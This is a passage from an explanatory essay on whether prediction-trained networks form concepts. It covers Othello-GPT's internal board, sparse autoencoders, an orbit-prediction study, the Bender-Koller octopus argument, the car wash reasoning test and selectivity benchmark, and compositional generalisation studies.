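Every sentence about any kind of car helps train the shared feature. The quirks of particular sentences tend to cancel out, while whatever is true of cars in general adds up. The feature also covers combinations that never occurred in the training text. If the text never mentions a taxi's battery, the shared feature still gives the network a basis for predicting one, which separate links would not.

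This explains why a car feature is useful for prediction, but training may not produce one, and the feature may not match what people mean by "car". If the text described cars and vans in the same way, a single feature for both would predict it just as well.

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tested whether a compact representation helps with new cases. Their networks predicted the next step of a ten-number signal generated by a hidden system with only three variables. When the signal had to pass through a small trained layer, the network could also predict systems it had never seen, and the layer's activity closely tracked the three hidden variables. Without that layer, the network learned its training data but failed on new systems, and even on the old ones viewed from a new angle. Language models don't usually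 have such a layer, so it is unclear how strongly their training favours compact features.

### Cats and outlines in unlabelled pictures

The best-known early example is a Google network that learned to detect cats. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was trained to reconstruct each frame from its internal activity, and a second term in the loss encouraged similar detectors to group together. The target again comes from the data, though this isn't quite prediction because nothing is hidden.

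The team used labels only after training, to score how well single neurons could tell cat faces from other pictures. The best neuron was right 74.8% of the time, while always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%. The best neuron in the same network before training scored 66%, so lucky selection from many neurons doesn't by itself explain the result. The best neuron for human faces scored 81.7%.

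When the researchers removed the frames in which a face-detection program had found a face, the score of the best face neuron fell to 72.5%, about the same as a simple filter's. The network therefore needed faces in its data but didn't need them labeled. Le and colleagues suggest that a baby might, in principle, learn to group faces in the same way. However, the cat neuron's score of 74.8% is not very good, and the non-cat pictures in its test were of random objects, so we don't know whether it could tell a cat from a small dog.

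Later networks learned much sharper concepts of objects. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) gave two copies of a network different crops of the same photograph and trained one copy to match the other's output. If one crop contains a car's wheel and the other its windscreen, the network does well by responding to what they share, the car. Maps of the image areas that the trained network weighted most heavily followed the outlines of objects, although nobody had given it any outlines. The same kind of network trained with labels produced much poorer outlines. People did help indirectly, since the photographs came from a collection in which most pictures have one prominent object.

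### A board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could form a concept of something that, unlike the objects in photographs, never appeared in its data. They used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

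"Emergent World Representations" describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". The model received no rules and no board, and it started with no information that C4 is next to C5. It was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this, because a model trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

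Beckmann and Queloz compare the finding that followed to a story in which you are playing a board game, and someone who has only heard the moves called out starts calling out legal moves too. You then look where they have been sitting and find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your board.

The researchers looked for the grid with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read a fact from a network's internal activity. They trained it on the activity after each move and the true state of each square (empty, black or white), leaving Othello-GPT's weights unchanged. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activity, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more powerful probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

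A good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the probe might itself be computing the board from traces of the moves. To rule this out, the team altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the model finish its prediction. If the model uses its internal board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board. The intervention cut the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that can't arise in legal play, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence of a concept in the sense used here, because the model's predictions depend on the representation even in situations unlike anything in its training.

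The poor result of the linear probe turned out to be the researchers' own doing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to report "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty", and got up to 99.6% of the squares right. Whose turn it is changes with every move, so the model keeps track of the discs from the point of view of the player about to move. They could then change the model's board by simple addition,

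$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where $x$ is the internal activity, $d$ is the direction the probe had found for "mine", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. This worked as well as the earlier and more complicated edits. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong version of it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing every probe score with a floor, the accuracy achievable from simple facts about the input without using the network. In Othello, a program that tracks who placed each disc but ignores the colour changes gets 80% of the squares right. The linear black-or-white probe scored 74% in Garg's analysis, so its score is no evidence of an internal board. The mine-or-yours probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%, so it must be picking up the colour changes.

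Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board in very similar ways. But the training data matter a lot. When Li and colleagues trained a version on championship games, of which they had only about 140,000, its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite an earlier finding that this version can predict a move after one sequence of play and reject it after another, even when both sequences lead to the same board. Cao and colleagues found that even the version trained on random games gives more total probability to illegal moves as the game goes on, reaching about 7% by move 58.

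### Features inside language models

A probe can find only what researchers decide to look for, and nobody has a full list of the concepts a large language model might contain. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders, which produce a list of candidate features without being told what to find. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from one of these. The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe the model's internal activity $a$ as a sum,

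$$a \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where each $d_j$ is a direction that stands for one candidate feature, $z_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The list can contain far more features than $a$ has numbers, but the training keeps nearly all the $z_j$ at zero for any given word. People, or other language models, then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name.

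The resulting list isn't the only possible one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activity can separate them without further assumptions. A list can also miss features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found only 9 of the 180 they were looking for in Othello-GPT, even though probes can read nearly the whole board. Another common fault is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one applies. For example, a "car" feature might stay inactive for taxis because there is already a "taxi" feature. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that absorption systematically spoiled the hierarchies that current methods extract from visual data.

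Luck may also affect how interpretable a feature is. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that an event early in the autoencoder's own training predicts how interpretable a feature will be 19,000 steps later. So an extracted feature is best treated as a hypothesis until someone has changed it and seen the model's behaviour change accordingly.

Probes on language models have had mixed results when compared with predictions from the text alone. Earlier researchers reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. Garg found that the spelling of a place's name alone predicts a good deal about its location in the world, but the probes recovered between 63% and 77% of what spelling left unexplained. For places within New York City, the probes did little or no better than spelling. Probes that seemed to read a user's age or education from the model's activity also did no better than a simple program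 using only the conversation's words.

The evidence for a concept of truth is stronger. Probes trained to separate true from false comparisons of numbers also classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with 97% accuracy. A program that used only the wording did no better than chance. However, Garg didn't test whether the model uses this information.

### When the features appear

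Some developers release copies of their models saved at many points during training, so researchers can follow concepts as they form. Researchers often use the Pythia family of small language models for this. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared one Pythia model after it had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion words or pieces of words. Early features tended to respond to particular words, while later ones covered whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. If the concept of a car forms the same way, a feature for the word "car" would appear before one for the general concept.

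Features that appear early in training may also shape later ones. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked features at seven points in the training of two Pythia models and identified a small group that appeared early. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in one model and 53% in the other belonged to hierarchies that had grown from this group.

Probes may detect a concept late. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) compared when the geometry of a model's internal activity changed with when what a probe could read rose most steeply. The geometric change came first for 11 of 12 concepts in one model and 9 of 12 in a larger one.

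Some abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting weights. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero and then jumped. The jump came at a different time in each run and never came in some of the smaller models. It coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that controls which earlier words feed into the current calculation. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task. The model therefore already had much of what it needed before the jump, but lacked the connection to the right earlier words.

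Models learn tasks in a fairly regular order, although the timing is partly random. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked four families of models on simple tasks and found that they mastered the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between models.

A model may also go through several wrong rules before it learns the right one. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), four models from the OLMo-2 family had to compare two named things by some value. All four first relied on how common the names were, and then on their position in the question. Only the two larger models eventually switched to comparing the values, one after about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other after about a trillion. Someone who tested a model too early in training, or tested too small a model, could therefore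 wrongly conclude that prediction produces only shortcuts.

### Good orbits without gravity

The best-known evidence against the optimistic view comes from simulated planets. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity.

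They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a language-model-style network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. Newton's law says that this force is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that had worked out the law should need few examples to apply it. Instead, its forces were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions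 and velocities led to the right law every time.

Part of this test was harder than it looks because the training data held almost no information about a planet's mass. A light planet's mass barely affects its own orbit around a heavy sun, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on each other. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system, which should have been enough to determine the masses. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and got another wrong formula. Missing masses can't explain why the network got distance wrong, since the data included distance.

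Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models from 2025 a planet's positions and ten of the forces, without saying what the numbers represented. The models' guesses for the remaining forces were mostly poor. These models had certainly read about Newton's law, but the test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as "car" and "Thursday". The network only partly learned which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

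With these changes, a network given 100 past positions still didn't learn Newton's law. Its activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the pattern was reversed, and the network encoded the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training therefore led to Kepler's description when the network had enough positions to use either one.

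The reply shows that a general-purpose network can come to represent force without anyone labelling it. But the researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, and their evidence comes only from probes, not interventions. The orbit study is still good evidence that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee the deeper concept, but it is much weaker evidence that prediction can't produce it.

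### Bundles of heuristics

Work by Vafa and colleagues also suggests that networks trained on Othello often learn just enough about the board to predict which moves can come next. They gave random labels to boards, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. A network that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and so did one with no earlier training on Othello. When they trained networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still implied exactly the right legal moves.

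Some of the conflict with the earlier probes is only apparent. If a probe gets 99.6% of squares right and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 right only about 77% of the time. Earlier training also helped a lot on less arbitrary tasks. A network that had learned to predict moves identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network trained from scratch.

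Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) described Othello-GPT's computation of the board as a bag of heuristics, meaning many small rules that each apply to a particular pattern on particular squares, instead of one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a way to find neurons that follow such rules. Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the model often computes its legal moves before it has finished computing the board. Changing the computed board still changed the moves in those positions, so the model was probably computing moves both with and without the board.

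A bag of heuristics can still produce a real representation of the board, and the interventions show that this one does. Having heuristics instead of a general rule would matter in a case that none of the heuristics covers. For example, a general rule for trapping discs would work on a larger board, but heuristics about particular squares would not.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training may produce "fractured" representations, where a network handles the same thing separately in several places, and "entangled" ones, where it mixes up things that should be independent. They compared pairs of small networks that each draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from a website where visitors had repeatedly selected and bred pictures they liked, and the other was trained in the ordinary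 way to copy the result. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth, while changing weights in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. Tests of the output could not have revealed this difference, because both networks produced the same picture.

This is a serious warning about judging concepts by performance, but it's unclear how far it applies to large models. A network that learns to copy one picture never has to reuse anything in a new context, whereas the shared car feature is useful because it can be reused.

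### Whether text alone can supply meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more fundamental objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it receives only form.

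Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in one person's place. It manages small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. They also imagine a model that is trained on a lot of computer code, but never on a program's inputs or outputs, and is then asked what a program would produce.

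Current language models could give sensible advice about the bear, since they have read a lot about bears and sticks. That doesn't settle the dispute, because Bender and Koller's argument is about what the words are connected to, and they could answer that the octopus has just heard more conversations.

One reply is to supply the connection between words and things. Bender and Koller accept that adding something like pictures to the text could make some meaning learnable, and many leading models now train on both. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) studied a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. After 1% of its training, the model already had features that responded both to a word and to pictures of what it names, although some of these features later came to represent something else entirely. However, a caption that says "car" is close to a label, so this is a less clear case of learning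 without labels than the cat detector. Researchers have also trained models on video and speech recorded from a single child's experience.

A second reply to Bender and Koller is that text carries more information about the world than they allow. Abdou and others, cited by Li and colleagues, found that a text-only model's representations of colour words partly match how colours relate in perception. Othello-GPT is a clearer case because it recovered a board from a list of symbols. Garg's analysis of Llama-2 suggests that text can also teach a model roughly where places are.

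But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board completely, whereas sentences about cars leave out most of what there is to know about them. Even in Othello, if you swapped left and right on Othello-GPT's internal board, every relation between squares and every prediction would stay the same. The model therefore couldn't learn from the lists of moves which version matched the real board. Similarly, a text-only model could learn how cars relate to roads, mud and water and still be unable to pick out the car in a photograph.

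*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions on Othello-GPT show a representation that the model acquired and uses. But it objects to inferring general understanding from this, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng did when he took the Othello work to show that language models build world models. A system can reason well with one representation, or map, without being able to make another when it needs one.

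Bender and Koller's argument is therefore compatible with a text-only model having concepts that it can use within text. To apply its concept of a car to an actual car in the driveway, the model would need some link to the driveway, such as a camera.

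## Why a system can have a concept and fail to use it

Even within text, a model may have a concept and not apply it when it matters. In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

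Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models how to get to a nearby car wash to wash a car. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 chose driving, the correct answer. Over ten runs each, five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. In most of the wrong answers, the models argued that walking such a short distance saves fuel.

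Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Sonar, a model from the company Perplexity, recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking even though it mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash.

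The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models chose it more often over ten runs. The other 28.5% of people presumably know what a car wash is for, but they had two buttons and little reason to think hard. A wrong answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

### Sweeping the distance

A right answer is also ambiguous, because a model may recommend driving whether or not the car needs to be at the car wash. One way to check is to remove that requirement. Somebody who only wants to buy a gift card there can walk, so a model that still recommends driving isn't responding to the requirement. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used comparisons of this kind.

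They began with seven models whose weights are public, which let them read the exact probability of each answer. Their score was

$$s = \ln\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

so a positive score favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where a short distance really is a good reason to walk. If the requirement settled the matter, the car wash score would stay below zero and would not change with distance.

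No model behaved like that. The car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did (the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.97), but it was lower by a roughly constant amount. With the destination 10 metres away, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1 for coffee, or odds of about 450 to 1 in favour of walking, and 2.4 for the car wash, or about 11 to 1. The requirement seems to have cut the odds by a factor of 40, but the model still favoured walking. It switched to driving at one kilometre, when the distance itself had become a reason to drive.

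GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving at the original test distance of 100 metres, and it did so for all six wordings of the question. But it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to give the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, it answered correctly in only one of ten runs.

The sweep has two weaknesses. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the scores reflect only their initial leaning. The coffee questions also never mention a car, so part of the shift could come from the word "car" alone making "drive" more likely.

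### Which requirements models miss

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions and tested 14 models on them. In 142 of the prompts, an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one option, but an unstated requirement rules it out. The table shows the average accuracy on these 142 prompts for each kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Example of a problem | Average accuracy |
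|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car isn't at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | A sofa is too heavy to carry on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, with accuracy ranging from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that people often write that a sofa is heavy or a shop is closed, but almost never that a car has to be at the car wash, because everybody knows it. A model that learns by predicting text would then have little training in stating such requirements.

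Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue. Some scenarios came in three versions. In one, for example, a car wash was 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest, which fits the distance sweep.

### Selectivity

Li and colleagues also rewrote these prompts so that the requirement no longer applied, and average accuracy fell to 73.9%. But most of the rewrites changed a lot of other wording, so the team built a stricter test, CORE-100, made of 100 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. The team kept a pair only if the edit changed which action was better and at least four of five human raters agreed on the better action in each version.

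They then measured selectivity,

$$S = p_{\text{present}} - p_{\text{absent}}$$

where $p_{\text{present}}$ is how often the model chooses the action that the requirement calls for when the requirement holds, and $p_{\text{absent}}$ is how often it chooses that action when the requirement doesn't hold. For Claude Opus 4.6 this is $1.00 - 0.18 = 0.82$. A model that always recommended driving would get full marks on an ordinary test of the car wash kind, but its selectivity would be $1 - 1 = 0$.

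The table shows five of the ten models. Li and colleagues calculated selectivity before rounding the other two columns.

| | Requirement present | Requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

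Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when counting only the questions with a requirement, and fourth by selectivity. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The human figure is probably too high, because the team used the same ratings to choose the questions.

All ten models applied a requirement that didn't exist more often than they missed a real one. Presence questions were again the exception. When the requirement held, the models chose the right action 73% of the time on presence questions and at least 92% of the time on every other kind. They recommended driving only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, so not all language models have this weakness.

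### How far prompting helps

Jo (2026) tried to fix the failure by changing the instructions (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six prompts. With no instructions, it never gave the right answer, which was to drive. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it was right 30% of the time. When Jo instead told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it was right 85% of the time.

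The "task" step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers under this prompt, the model had described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it had described the task in terms of the person. A language model's next words depend on the ones it has already written, so once the model has written about getting the car there, "drive" becomes a likely answer.

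These gains can be fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same instructions, but only 0% to 30% of the time when they appeared inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching app. In one reply, the model recommended walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo attributes the drop to the app's instructions to lead with the main point, which made the model answer before reasoning. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two prompts differ in many other ways.

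Jo tested only the version of the question in which driving is correct, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues found that this is a real risk. When they told GPT-5.4 that before answering it should list the conditions that must hold, the share of their 500 prompts that it got right in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction hardly changed the model's answers when the requirement held, but it made the model apply absent requirements 4.9 percentage points more often and lowered its selectivity by 0.044.

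Across three such prompts and four models, only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.041. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. It barely changed the model's accuracy on questions where the requirement held, so testing only those questions would have missed the harm.

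Most of these models already did well when the requirement held, so they had little room to improve there. Jo's model started at zero on its one question, and its gain may be largely real. To check, someone would need to run Jo's prompt on the gift card version too.

### Newer models

Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, asked a similar question in consumer chat products. By May 2026, 55 of 89 runs had produced the right answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong with its reasoning mode off and right with it on, while GPT-5.4 was wrong both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in a mode that sets the amount of reasoning automatically. Horrocks scored only one reply per run, so luck may explain some of these results.

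Success on the famous question also proves less than it did in February. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the models have learned the example because people discussed it on Reddit. The question about new tyres is a better test because it has the same structure but is not as well known. Li and colleagues ran it in July 2026 on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not their successors.

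Those successors do somewhat better on a harder test. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests. Each contains something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. The team selected requests that had made a strong model fail, so these scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, but they suggest that the weakness was shrinking gradually in the first half of 2026.

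### The frame problem

In 1969, when AI programs reasoned from facts written in formal logic, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, which they called the frame problem. A rule stating that walking changes a person's location doesn't imply that the person's car stays at home. Somebody has to add that, and also that walking doesn't change the car's colour, the price of petrol or anything else. The name later came to cover the broader problem of picking out the few relevant facts without checking all the others.

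Jo calls the car wash question a clean modern example because it omits the car's location. But even when the prompt included the fact that the car was in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to treat it as relevant and was still wrong 70% of the time.

In a language model, many parts of a prompt influence the answer at once, with strengths that depend on training. The model therefore doesn't have to go through an endless list of facts one at a time, but a requirement that should decide the answer may become only one influence among several, as the distance sweep suggests. Selectivity comes close to measuring the broader frame problem, because a model scores well only if it acts on requirements that apply and ignores those that don't.

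### Missing or outweighed

The models that recommend walking may lack the relevant concept. They might associate car washes with cars and driving without representing that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Or they may have the concept, but the short distance influences their answer more.

After Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. This is some evidence that the concept is outweighed, although the question nearly gives the answer away.

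CORE-100 provides better evidence. Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the requirement but not the answer, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's fabric cover, made no difference. Being told the couch was heavy wouldn't have helped a model that didn't know how weight affects carrying.

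Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but it is suppressed. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but went along with the request in 44% of cases. When the team took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, each model identified the problem more than 90% of the time. This is not very surprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem in all of these cases. The result is also little evidence about the cases in which a model did the task without objecting, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies and about 60% of DeepSeek R1's.

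Claude Sonnet 4.5 very likely had the concept, because Jo's four headings contained nothing about cars, yet the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash. The evidence is weaker for the small models in the distance sweep, where an association between "car" and "drive" could explain much of the shift.

A concept, as defined earlier, has to be something a system *can* use, but the system may not always use it. A child who knows that the car has to be there might also say "walk" if asked quickly. But if a model never used that requirement, however people phrased the question and however much it reasoned first, there would be no reason to credit it with the concept.

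All of this evidence comes from what the models write. A more direct test would resemble the one on Othello-GPT's internal board. Researchers would look for the internal activity that represents the need for the car to be at the car wash, strengthen it, and see whether the model switched to recommending driving for a wash but still recommended walking for a gift card. Li and colleagues suggest using their matched pairs for such experiments.

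## How known skills combine into tasks that were never trained

The chat models that recommended walking to the car wash mostly had the facts they needed but didn't put them together. Robots can fail to combine skills in the same way. A robot that has learned to carry a bucket, squeeze a sponge and wipe a table may still be unable to wash a car.

### What washing a car adds to its parts

| Part | Where a household robot might have learned it | What is different with a car |
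|---|---|---|
| Fetch water | Filling a pan | It takes a bucketful, carried outside |
| Add soap | Washing dishes | The soap has to go in before the wiping starts |
| Wipe a surface | Wiping a table | The surface is curved, too big to reach from one spot and easy to scratch |
| Rinse | Holding a plate under the tap | The water has to come to the car |
| Judge when it is clean | Checking a plate | Nobody can see all the sides at once, and wet paint hides streaks |

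A robot washing a car would also have to learn the order of the steps. Wiping before rinsing off the grit scratches the paint, and washing the doors before the roof means washing them again. Five parts can be ordered in $5! = 120$ ways, most of which don't get the car clean.

Each step must also leave things ready for the next one, with the bucket within reach and enough water left to rinse. Finally, the robot needs a stopping condition. If it learned to wipe from demonstrations on small tables, it may have learned to stop after six strokes, which is too few to clean a van.

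Psychologists call transfer near when the new task closely resembles the old one, and far when it doesn't. Washing a van after learning to wash cars is near transfer. Using soap on a greasy engine because it worked on a frying pan is farther. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) point out that distance has several dimensions, such as subject matter, physical setting and time, so a task can be near in one respect and far in another.

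Compositional generalisation means succeeding at a new combination of parts that were each learned separately. It matters because the number of combinations grows too quickly for anyone to demonstrate them all. Ten tools, ten objects and ten places make 1,000 possible jobs.

### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) tested networks on SCAN, a small made-up language of commands. For example, a network given "walk left twice" has to output "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". A network trained on a random 80% of the roughly 20,000 commands got nearly all the others right.

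In a harder test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, while verbs such as "walk" appeared in every kind of combination. Anyone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Networks trained on short commands also did badly on commands that required longer sequences of actions.

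Here too, the training examples fit more than one rule. "Jump" always meant a single jump, so a network could treat it as a complete command instead of a verb, and the loss did not penalise this.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni largely fixed the failure by changing the training instead of the type of network. They trained a standard network on a long series of small games in which words changed meaning from one game to the next. "Jump" might mean walk in one game, for example. Each game gave the network a few examples and then tested it on new combinations. Remembering a word's meaning from earlier games didn't help, so to lower its loss the network had to infer the meanings from the examples and combine them.

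After this practice, the network made errors on about 1% or less of the "jump" commands. In a similar test with nonsense words, it did about as well as people, who got roughly 80% right. But it still failed completely on commands that needed longer outputs than any in its training. The network therefore learned to put new words into familiar structures, but not to build bigger structures.

The researchers never taught the network the particular combinations in the test, but they trained the habit of combining about as directly as they could. Children may get plenty of similar practice without anyone planning it, since they constantly hear known words in new sentences.

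### Combinations that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A model may also fail a test of an ability it already has. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

Early in training, a generator typically produced something close to one of the training pictures, such as a large blue circle. From around 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost every time, while others kept failing.

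The researchers also tried requesting a stronger blue than any in the training data, and strengthening the pattern for "blue" directly in the generator's internal activity. Both methods began working at about 6,000 steps in all five runs. So the generators could combine the two properties well before ordinary prompts got them to do so, and in some runs ordinary prompts never did.

Even if pushing "blue" harder did part of the generator's work, the generator still had to keep the circle small, and the same push failed earlier in training. The team also took the part of a finished generator that processes prompts and put it into an earlier version. The earlier version could then draw the right picture too, starting from about the same point in training as with the push. It had mostly lacked the link between the prompt and an ability it already had.

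How soon a generator learns a property depends on how much that property changes the picture. Park and colleagues call this the concept signal,

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

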